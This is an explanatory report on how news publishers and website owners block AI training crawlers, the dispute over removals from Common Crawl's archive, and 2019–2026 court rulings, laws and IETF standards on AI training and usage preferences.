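News outlets rated as accurate or politically neutral were more likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked up 3,668 outlets on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers' politics and accuracy. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. Among politically neutral outlets, 58 percent blocked it, compared with 19.6 percent on the left and 4.1 percent on the right. According to Lawenda, Steinacker-Olsztyn and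 colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. In their sample, 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites, and popularity alone didn't explain the difference.

Such ratings depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used a measure based on readers. Earlier researchers had matched half a million Twitter accounts to US voter records and calculated which websites Democrats and Republicans shared. Of the sites shared by both groups, 18.5 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7 percent of the sites shared mostly by either party. In September 2022, before ChatGPT, sites with mixed and partisan audiences had blocked CCBot at nearly the same low rate, so the gap is recent. A likely reason is that a newspaper with subscribers can lose business when a chatbot repeats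 its reporting, while a campaigning site exists mainly to spread its message.

It is less clear how much blocking has changed the training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a large English dataset made from Common Crawl, and found that the share of text from sites with partisan audiences rose from 27.7 percent in 2020 to 31 percent in 2025. They don't claim that blocking caused the rise. They also report much larger increases between the periods before and after 2023, of 54.6 percent for the left and 43.5 percent for the right. The two sets of numbers are hard to reconcile, and the smaller change is safer to quote.

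They also used the scoring program of FineWeb's makers to test whether the educational quality of the text had fallen, and found that it had improved slightly. But more than 20 percent of the text collected before 2024 in the dataset's educational subset came from pages that were closed to CCBot by August 2025. Developers can keep using the old copies, which will slowly go out of date.

A rich company can also pay for access to sites that block crawlers. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* signed agreements with OpenAI and allowed its crawlers while blocking others. The loss of good journalism therefore most affects university groups and small developers who depend on Common Crawl.

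### Whether crawlers obey

All these figures count requests not to crawl, which a crawler can ignore. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, and Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers complied. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that in both studies the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied with robots.txt.

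Over 40 days, Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt files on their own institution's websites in steps and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves. The bots obeyed less often as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. A crawler's operator loses little by slowing down but loses the data by obeying a rule that closes the site, so compliance is weakest for the rules that site owners care about most.

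Much of the dispute over whether AI companies obey robots.txt concerns pages fetched to answer a user's question. Longpre and colleagues mention accusations in 2024 that AI companies had bypassed the file on publishers' sites, and suggest that the companies may have applied it to training crawlers but not to these live requests. A company can argue that it is acting for a reader, much as a browser does. But if a chatbot opens a page for a user and its developer later trains on the conversation, text from a site that blocked GPTBot can still end up in a model.

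These tests can provide little evidence about crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers, which cause much of the trouble for volunteer hosts. Well-known companies' training crawlers seem to mostly follow robots.txt, but the file has little effect on operators who don't want to be identified.

### Blocking in the network

Website owners who wanted to block crawlers rather than ask them to stay away turned to Cloudflare. Its servers stand between visitors and about a fifth of all websites, so it can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. Cloudflare identifies crawlers by the names they give, their network addresses and their behavior. In mid-2024 it began to offer customers a simple switch that blocked AI crawlers. Since July 2025 it has asked the owner of every new domain whether to block them. News reports often called this blocking by default, although owners can decline.

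Website owners might block AI crawlers because they get few visitors in return. In July 2025, according to Cloudflare figures reported by PPC Land, Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 38,000 pages for every visitor that Anthropic's products sent to a website, while OpenAI's fetched 1,091. Cloudflare can't count visitors from apps that don't pass on where they came from, so the true ratios may be lower, but they would have to be far lower to resemble those of traditional search engines.

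A network block stops a crawler that ignores robots.txt, as long as Cloudflare recognises the crawler, but researchers can't see the block. Lawenda's crawler collected only the files that sites publish, so its count of opt-outs is probably too low. Seven startups' servers refused requests from Mehri and colleagues for a robots.txt file, perhaps because of a firewall. The researchers counted all seven as open to every crawler because the 2022 standard treats such a refusal as permission to crawl.

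Network blocking also gives Cloudflare a large say in who may crawl the web. Its customers choose whether to block AI crawlers, but Cloudflare decides which crawlers count as AI crawlers and what to ask new customers.

### The dispute over Common Crawl's archive

Blocking CCBot with robots.txt or a firewall does not affect pages that Common Crawl has already stored. Publishers who blocked the crawler in 2023 could still find 15 years of their work in the archive, and some asked the foundation to remove it.

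*The New York Times* sent Common Crawl a notice in July 2023 asking it to remove the newspaper's content. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper counted at least 16 million records from its websites in Common Crawl. In November 2023, a spokesman said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rightholders, made a similar request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer confirmed that about half of the content belonging to the alliance's members had been removed from the archive. PPC Land reports that other publishers were told that removal was 50, then 70, then 80 percent complete.

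In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that much of this material was still in Common Crawl's files. In the article's opening, reprinted in beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work*, he accuses Common Crawl of giving AI companies a "back door" to paywalled journalism and of apparently lying to publishers. Reisner found many articles from the *Times* and from Danish publishers in the files. According to the storage system's modification records, no content file had changed since 2016.

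Reisner also tried the search page on Common Crawl's website, the only way for people without technical skills to check the archive. For nytimes.com, it showed "no captures" in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained *Times* articles. The page showed the same false result in several crawls for more than 1,000 other domains, many of which belonged to publishers who had sent legal requests. At least one publisher had used the page and concluded that its articles were gone.

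Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied that the foundation had lied and said it had never described removal as instantaneous or complete. He explained that Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, which archivists treat as permanent, and can't edit the files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher objects, the foundation leaves that publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its public search tools.

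Deleting a publisher's work from Common Crawl's stored files is laborious but possible. A WARC file holds thousands of pages one after another, and a separate index records where each page begins. Removing one page moves all the pages after it, so the foundation would have to rewrite the file and correct the index, then do the same for every other file that contains the publisher's work. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) lists more than two million Dutch articles as removed in November 2025 after a demand from the anti-piracy group BREIN. "Removed" could mean that Common Crawl deleted the articles from the stored files, which would show that it can do so when pressed, or that it only hid them from the search tools, which would repeat the problem Reisner described.

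Skrenta's explanation accounts for the false search results better than for the progress reports. A publisher told that half of its content has been removed from the archive will reasonably think that half the copies no longer exist. Skrenta didn't answer when Reisner asked where the percentages came from.

Many paywalled news sites send the whole article to every visitor, along with a program that covers the text if the visitor has no subscription. Publishers chose this design partly so that search engines could read the articles. CCBot doesn't run such programs, so it stores the full article. Skrenta is right that the crawler doesn't log in or break through anything, but anyone who downloads the archive gets for free what readers have to pay for, and the publishers never agreed to that.

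Skrenta has also defended the collection on principle, telling Reisner that "the robots are people too" and that publishers who didn't want their work on the internet shouldn't have put it there. Gil Elbaz, the founder, had been more careful in 2012, when he said that everything was fine as long as people stuck to fair use and respected the copyright in the data.

### Money and responsibility

Publishers' suspicions grew when AI companies began to fund Common Crawl. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each, about as much as Elbaz's family foundation had given in an average year. Skrenta responds that such donations cover a small fraction of Common Crawl's needs, which he puts at millions of dollars, and that no donor controls what it collects or removes. Playwire's *Common Crawl is an AI training pipeline publishers are done pretending otherwise* attributes more than 60 percent of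 2024 donations to organizations linked to AI companies. Playwire sells advertising services to publishers, and its count includes the Schmidt Foundation, a philanthropy. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with Skrenta's account unless Common Crawl had substantial income besides donations.

Common Crawl had the same views about open access long before the donations arrived, so they don't prove influence. Its work with developers is better evidence that it has moved closer to the industry. Its staff have helped write papers on preparing training data, and it hosts several AI datasets, including one for the chipmaker Nvidia. This work is hard to reconcile with Skrenta's description of the foundation as "a bunch of dusty bookshelves". He used the phrase to reject Baack's proposal that Common Crawl require anyone who uses its data to say so. Such a rule would have taken the foundation almost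 no effort and would have helped authors learn where their work had gone, although Common Crawl would have struggled to enforce it.

### The publishers' letters of 2026

In September 2025, two months before Reisner's article, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a list of every legal opt-out request it received, because many users of the archive didn't know about the requests. Developers can use the list to see which sites object, but it doesn't stop them from using the pages.

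On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a US trade group, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* sets out its demands, which were that the foundation delete articles on request, forbid AI uses in its terms, and warn users that ignoring an opt-out breaches those terms. A ban on AI uses would also cover the university researchers who use the archive to build translation software or detect hate speech.

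The June letter from Digital Content Next went further. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, quotes its central claim that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Under this reading, Common Crawl needs permission before it copies an article, and publishers shouldn't have to join a list. The group's lawyers were also considering whether the foundation's statements about removal amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation, a claim that wouldn't depend on how a court ruled on fair use. They said Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed that it was following a removal request, then claimed after long delays that technical costs prevented it.

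Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. In an update to Common Crawl's users that week, he pointed to the foundation's work on standards that would let websites state their preferences about AI. Publishers would still have to object under those standards. No lawsuit against the foundation seems to have followed, and it has continued to crawl. Its November 2026 release covers 34.2 million registered domains.

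Deleting the publishers' articles from Common Crawl's archive wouldn't remove the copies that companies already have. Developers have made more than 50 datasets from the archive, including C4 and FineWeb, and people have downloaded these datasets tens of millions of times. Deletion would, however, make it harder for new developers to get the articles and for authors to prove that the archive ever contained them.

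### Archives and researchers

The blocks also affect archivists and scholars who have nothing to do with commercial AI. Longpre and colleagues found that about a third of the sites that restricted at least one of the other organisations they studied also restricted the Internet Archive. Some site owners got tired of looking up crawlers' names and blocked them all. Others blocked archives so that AI companies couldn't get their pages there. Terms that allow only non-commercial use are meant to let scholars in, but sites with such terms often have a robots.txt file that blocks scholars' crawlers too.

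Tori Noble argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that journalists, security researchers and people who investigate discrimination depend on automated access to public pages. Noble accepted that AI crawlers put a heavy load on some sites and that publishers' financial worries were understandable. The harm to archives is harder to measure than the load on servers, because there is no record of the pages that nobody saved. It may also last longer, because even if a publisher lets crawlers back in, they cannot recover pages that changed or disappeared while they were blocked.

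Each site that blocks Common Crawl also makes its archive less representative of the web. More than 10,000 research articles cite the archive, many on subjects other than AI. A historian who uses it to study the news of 2025 will find partisan sites better represented than careful ones. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, wrote that the archive should represent the open web's languages and cultures, and the foundation has been working on languages it covers poorly.

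Other people are trying to make the archive harder to alter undetected. Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) describes how volunteers computed fingerprints covering all 339 billion page captures in Common Crawl and recorded them on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to change. Anyone can now check whether a stored page has changed since 26 September 2026. The volunteers worry that AI will make it easy to forge or tamper with old pages. Their records don't stop Common Crawl from deleting an article. But the volunteers treat any change to the archive as damage, while the publishers think some changes are overdue.

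Research on blocking relies on web archives. Longpre and colleagues read old robots.txt files in the Wayback Machine, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took theirs from Common Crawl, whose releases each had valid files for an average of 409,000 of the million sites they studied. If a site uses a firewall to block both archives, later researchers won't be able to recover even its robots.txt file or find out when it began to refuse AI crawlers.

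## What courts and legislators decided, 2019 to 2026

Digital Content Next was describing US law when it told Common Crawl that copyright is not an opt-out regime. In 2019, the European Union allowed data mining unless rights holders opt out. Congress has passed no comparable rule, so American judges apply the four fair-use factors to AI training case by case, and nearly all their rulings date from 2025 and 2026.

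### Training on published work

Anthropic got its books in two ways, which allowed a court to compare the methods. It downloaded more than seven million copies from Books3 and two shadow libraries. Later it bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Three writers, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued the company in 2024.

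In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled on each use separately. He held that training was fair use because Anthropic had used the books to build a system that writes new text, and the authors didn't claim that it had given users copies of their books. Alsup compared their worry about competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to rival books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy. But keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and Alsup ordered a trial on that part of the case.

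Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. It covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. US law lets a jury award between $750 and $150,000 per work, depending partly on whether the infringement was deliberate, so a trial could in theory have cost Anthropic from $360 million to $72 billion.

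Alsup had ruled that the training was lawful before Anthropic settled, but the company was still at risk because of how it had obtained the books. Mills calls the settlement a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, which obscures what Anthropic was paying for.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge of the same court, also decided for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Chhabria considered whether this might harm the market for their books. Llama could reproduce the text, but tests designed to make it do so produced no more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book. The authors might also lose licence fees, but Chhabria found this argument circular, because Meta would owe them fees only if the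 law already required a licence.

The third possibility was that people would use a model to flood the market with competing books that didn't copy the originals. Chhabria called this market dilution and expected it to defeat the fair use defence in many cases. He thought it would hurt writers of typical romances or spy novels more than famous authors. But the 13 authors had offered no meaningful evidence of it, so Meta won. The ruling applied only to those authors and left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pieces of pirated books while downloading them by torrent.

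Market dilution describes what happened to illustrators such as Greg Rutkowski better than the older theories, and the US Copyright Office had supported a version of it the month before. But it is hard to reconcile with the usual rule that copyright protects authors against copying, not against competition from different books. An author who relies on it will have to show that AI-written books reduced sales, and probably also that sales would not have fallen without training on protected books.

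Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer. The developer, Ross Intelligence, wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. After Thomson Reuters refused to license its material, Ross got training text based on the headnotes from a contractor, LegalEase. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* describes Thomson Reuters's argument that this was bad faith and that Ross could have used the judicial opinions it already had.

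In February 2025 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a Delaware trial court, changed his mind about the case and found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reports. He accepted the lost-licence argument that both California judges later rejected. In a passage quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Bibas wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its data that way.

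The Third Circuit upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for "a highly similar purpose", hoping to become a direct competitor.

Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling extends. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, thinks it should worry companies that make generative AI (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Mills goes further and reads it to mean that training is never fair use where a market for licences exists or is emerging. On that reading most large publishers would win, since many already sell such licences. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower and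 rests on direct competition for a similar purpose. Ross's program only helped lawyers find existing opinions, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges took care to say that the case was not about generative AI.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to the first half of the ruling. Under a doctrine called merger, copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. A headnote restates a point of law from a public document, often in nearly the same words, so the group thinks the court has given a private company rights over text that is too close to the law itself.

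The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The two California rulings don't bind other courts. The material in the three cases came from bookshops, shadow libraries and a subscription service, not from pages gathered from the open web. The newspapers' suits against OpenAI in New York test the use of such pages more directly. *The New York Times* filed the first suit in December 2023, and Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI* reports that the owner of *USA Today* joined the litigation in autumn 2026.

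### Robots.txt in US courts

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag and IGN, sued OpenAI in April 2025 and accused it of crawling pages that the publisher's robots.txt files disallowed. It alleged copyright infringement and a violation of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. A measure qualifies if visitors need something the owner has authorised, such as a password or a decryption key, to get access.

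In December 2025 Sidney Stein, the New York judge in charge of the OpenAI cases, dismissed the section 1201 claim. A crawler can fetch a page without doing anything to the robots.txt file, and Stein compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The dismissal did not affect the ordinary copyright claims. A robots.txt file may still help a site's owner, for instance as evidence that a crawler's operator knew the owner objected, much as eBay used its file in 2000.

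Reddit's users own their posts, so Reddit needed a claim that didn't depend on owning copyright. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court for breach of its user agreement, trespass and unfair competition. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic argued that these were in substance copyright claims, which belong in federal court. A similar argument had succeeded in 2024, when Judge Alsup dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the data seller Bright Data. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright system for posts it didn't own.

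Reddit used section 1201 in a second suit, filed in October 2025 against the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It accused them of taking its posts from Google's results pages by evading Google's barriers against bots. Reddit had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and it alleged that the post's text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Mills reports that Canadian publishers made circumvention claims against Anthropic in October 2026.

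Both of these suits concern real barriers, so they have a better chance than Ziff Davis's claim. They also give website owners a reason to use barriers instead of robots.txt requests. A publisher that wants the protection of section 1201 has to put its pages behind a login, a paywall or a bot check, which also keeps out archivists and researchers who would have respected robots.txt.

### Valid refusals in Europe

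The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions that allow text and data mining. Article 3 covers scientific research, and rightholders can't opt out of it or override it by contract. Article 4 covers mining more generally, but it doesn't apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the work "in an appropriate manner". For online content, this can be done by machine-readable means, such as a text file. Unless the research exception applies, a developer then needs a licence to mine the work.

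The directive's preamble says that a website's terms and conditions can carry a reservation, but it doesn't specify whether a reservation written in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. That question became the main dispute in *Kneschke v. LAION*. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, had sold pictures through a stock agency whose terms prohibited automated programs. LAION downloaded one of the pictures in 2021 to check whether it matched its description.

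Kneschke lost in both courts. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court applied the research exception because LAION gave its dataset away for research, even though companies could use it too. The judges were also inclined to accept the agency's terms as machine-readable, since modern software can interpret ordinary sentences. In December 2025 the higher court in Hamburg ruled that LAION could also rely on the general exception. It held that a reservation had to be machine-readable with the technology available at the time of copying, and that Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably interpret such terms in 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

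An Amsterdam court took a strict view of robots.txt in October 2024. Dutch news publishers had used their files to block certain AI crawlers by name, but not crawlers in general, and the court found that this did not reserve their rights against HowardsHome, a news monitoring service. This view favours owners who block all crawlers over those who block only named AI crawlers. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* contrasts the two courts' conclusions, one treating a reservation as a declaration to people and the other as a protocol for machines.

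The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has not yet ruled on any of this. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November. He advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles, but he also gave his own answers to them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers that the general mining exception normally permits training.

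According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German article about the opinion, Szpunar attaches two conditions. Developers must respect reservations, and they may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, or bypass technical protection. He accepts robots.txt as a usual way to make a reservation, including by listing Google-Extended there to refuse Google's AI training. Terms of service might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them. This is close to the position of the higher court in Hamburg. It would mean that a reservation in a site's terms could be valid against a 2026 crawler even if the same wording was invalid against a 2021 one.

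Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the court, and he called some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional. The judges have only begun deliberating. If they follow him, robots.txt will be a practical tool for companies that run their own servers, but much less useful to people who publish on someone else's site and can't edit the file.

### The AI Act's copyright duties

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting copyright holders' reservations. The Act's preamble extends this duty to models sold in the EU but trained elsewhere, so that developers cannot avoid it by training in a country with looser rules. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15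 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can show that they comply. Signatories promise to run crawlers that follow robots.txt as defined in RFC 9309, the 2022 standard. They also promise not to get around paywalls, to exclude recognised piracy sites, and to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused. RFC 9309 describes robots.txt as a request, but following it is now part of how signatories show that they obey the law. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) reports that this worried some of the engineers working on the standard's successor, who feared the EU was using a global technical standard to extend its own rules to other countries. Keller thinks the Code's text doesn't support this reading.

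Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. KIberblick reports that Szpunar pointed to this summary when he considered how rightholders could check whether a company had respected their reservations. The summary is a weak check because the Commission's template requires developers to name only the largest 10 percent of crawled domains, measured by the amount of content taken, and smaller companies can name fewer. The list may include a national newspaper but almost certainly not the radio hobbyist's site. Even the owner of a listed site can't tell from the summary which pages the developer copied, or whether it copied them before or after the owner objected.

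### What models memorise and chatbots repeat

The mining exception covers copies made for analysis, so it may not cover text that a model can reproduce. GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, and that this was a reproduction the exception did not cover. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who requested the lyrics, responsible for the output.

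A week earlier, the High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stability AI had imported an infringing copy, namely the model itself. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this because the model doesn't store the pictures. Getty received permission to appeal. The cases differ in their facts as well as in law, since GEMA could show that the model in its case reproduced the lyrics almost completely. If the German view prevails, a developer could train a model lawfully and still be unable to distribute it in Germany without removing what it has memorised.

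Szpunar thought Like Company's stronger claim concerned live answers. When a user asks Gemini about the news, it can fetch current articles and write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. EU press publishers have a separate right over the online use of their articles, which protects the wording but not the facts. In his view, a chatbot's operator may infringe this right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting past a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The operator is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it.

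Szpunar's opinion gives publishers less than it seems to, because it would allow a chatbot to restate the facts in new words, and a newspaper can still lose readers that way. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, also objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. Keller gives one reason to doubt it, noting that at the end of 2025 a publisher could refuse Google's AI summaries only by leaving Google's search index altogether. Other scholars, worried about the opposite mistake, warned in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals, without solving the problems of creators' consent or pay.

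### The suit against Brave

Many AI companies get web text from a supplier instead of crawling the web themselves. Brave, best known for its web browser, also runs a search engine and sells other companies access to its index. It charges $5 per 1,000 searches, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). On 2 November 2026, *The New York Times* sued Brave in New York, and three regional papers, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Orlando Sentinel* and the *New York Daily News*, filed a separate suit the same day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* that the papers accuse Brave of selling scraped articles to AI companies and bypassing paywalls.

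The newspapers named several alleged buyers, including Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI, but sued none of them in these cases. In its complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026), the *Daily News* describes Brave as both a burglar and "an AI 'fence' that sells stolen content to third parties". Brave says it does what every search engine does.

US courts have tolerated search engines copying pages to build an index, largely because the results sent people to the source. A chatbot operator that buys results from Brave may send nobody there. The closest precedent is probably *Meltwater*, in which a company that sold news excerpts to its customers lost. But the comparison to a dealer in stolen goods is inexact, because copying a page doesn't deprive its owner of it, and Brave's customers may have lawful uses for what they buy. The court will have to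 decide whether a copy made for search keeps its protection when the results are sold for use by another machine.

Common Crawl's archive is free, which helps it on the first fair-use factor, but it distributes whole pages, while a search service can limit itself to extracts. In Germany, LAION's victory strengthens the legal position of non-profit suppliers, at least as long as they work for research and don't give a company that controls them privileged access to the results.

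### Countries with a different kind of rule

Japan adopted a broader exception than the EU, and did so earlier. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone, including companies, copy works for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying what the works express. Owners have no general right to opt out. The exception doesn't apply where copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, and government guidance from 2024 gives the example of copying a database that is sold for data analysis. The guidance also suggests that ignoring a block in robots.txt may count against a developer if the owner seems likely to sell such a database. Singapore's 2021 law similarly lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for data analysis, and contracts can't override this exception.

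UK law allows mining only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's, and received about 11,500 responses. Of those who answered through its online survey, 3 percent supported the proposal and 88 percent wanted developers to need a licence in every case. These figures don't measure public opinion, because organised creators were more likely than others to reply. In March 2026 the government said that it no longer had a preferred option. In December 2025 a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed that developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed if they paid royalties, and that owners could not refuse.

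### Access, source and market harm

So far, courts have punished developers most heavily for where they got their copies. Before scanning costs, seven million second-hand books at an assumed $10 each would have cost Anthropic $70 million, less than a twentieth of the settlement. Chhabria was more lenient about piracy than Alsup because he judged the downloads by the purpose they served. But developers can't count on other judges agreeing with him, and Szpunar's opinion and the EU's Code of Practice both rule out pirate sources. Large companies can adapt by buying books, which volunteer groups such as EleutherAI can't do.

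An open web page is a legally safer source than a shadow library, at least in Europe, where copyright owners in effect permit text and data mining unless they validly reserve their rights. In the United States, the outcome is likely to depend more on market harm, which favours owners who can show that they have lost customers or sold licences, such as Thomson Reuters and the large newspapers.

Small authors have much weaker legal options. The *Bartz* class shrank from seven million downloaded copies to about 482,000 works, partly because many files were duplicates and partly because it included only books whose owners had registered their copyright in the United States in time. Americans who write blog posts and forum comments almost never register them, and they can't sue for infringement until they do. If they register only after the copying began, they can't claim statutory damages, the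 per-work awards that put Anthropic at such risk, and would have to prove what each post was worth.

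## New ways to refuse, permit or charge, 2024 to 2026

A blogger who can't afford a lawsuit can still object in advance through robots.txt, but only by asking crawlers not to fetch a page. Someone who wants Google to list a site in search results but not train its Gemini models on it has to state what Google may do with a page after fetching it. Engineers call such a statement a usage preference. From 2024 to 2026, engineers, AI companies, publishers and Creative Commons proposed machine-readable formats for usage preferences, and some of the proposals included a price.

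Google had already introduced a similar control, Google-Extended, in September 2023. Website owners can put this name in robots.txt, although no crawler uses it. Google fetches pages with its ordinary crawler, then checks the rules for Google-Extended before training Gemini on them. Other companies ignore the name, so an owner who wanted to refuse them all still had to list many others.

In May 2024 OpenAI promised a more ambitious tool, Media Manager, which would let creators tell the company which works they owned and whether it could train on them. OpenAI said the tool would recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, so an illustrator could have refused training even on copies on websites she didn't control. The company planned to have it ready by 2025 but has not released it.

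### Two years of work on a common vocabulary

At the Internet Architecture Board's workshop in September 2024, publishers and AI companies disagreed about whether opting out was a good thing. One AI company wasn't worried, because it thought there were "plenty of tokens available" even if many sites refused. But Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants quickly agreed the existing arrangement served nobody, since publishers had to find out separately how each company handled refusals.

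The participants considered several places to record a preference. AI companies already read robots.txt, but its rules don't carry over to copies of a page on other sites. A preference embedded in an image file travels with the image, but websites often strip out such data to make files smaller or protect privacy, and plain text cannot hold embedded data. A registry could recognise a work by its digital fingerprint wherever it appeared, as Media Manager was supposed to, but several participants doubted that one could cover the whole internet. The participants agreed to leave enforcement and audits for later, although the reason they gave most often for distrust was the lack of any way to monitor compliance.

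In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group to write a standard. The group divided the work into two drafts. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) defines the uses that a preference can cover. *AI Preference Attachment* (IETF, 2025) adds a new kind of line, Content-Usage, to robots.txt. The line gives a preference and, optionally, the path it applies to.

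The group expected to finish in September 2025, but several participants raised fundamental objections during the final review. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports their argument that AI is a technique, while publishers care about what their content is used for. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, for example, so a publisher who refused all use of AI might unintentionally disappear from search results.

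The editors therefore proposed three new categories. One covered training foundation models, and another covered using a page to produce answers for an AI system's users. The third, search, was a narrow form of the second that required a link to the source and allowed only word-for-word excerpts. The radio hobbyist could then refuse training and AI answers but accept search. A search engine that respected this could list the post and quote a sentence from it, but couldn't write its own paragraph on how to replace the capacitors. Publishers wanted Google to offer this combination. In 2025 they could keep their text out of its AI summaries and stay in the search index, but the page tags that did this also removed or shortened the ordinary excerpt in search results.

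The group had still not finished a year later. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute and took part in the 2024 workshop, reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that by autumn 2026 the members had nearly settled the definition of training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. They were still arguing about AI answers and other uses after training. Few websites had tried the new rules. In August 2026 the website-auditing company Lumar found only demonstrations by the drafts' own authors, and noted that the attachment draft had lapsed (*AIPREF Content-Usage*).

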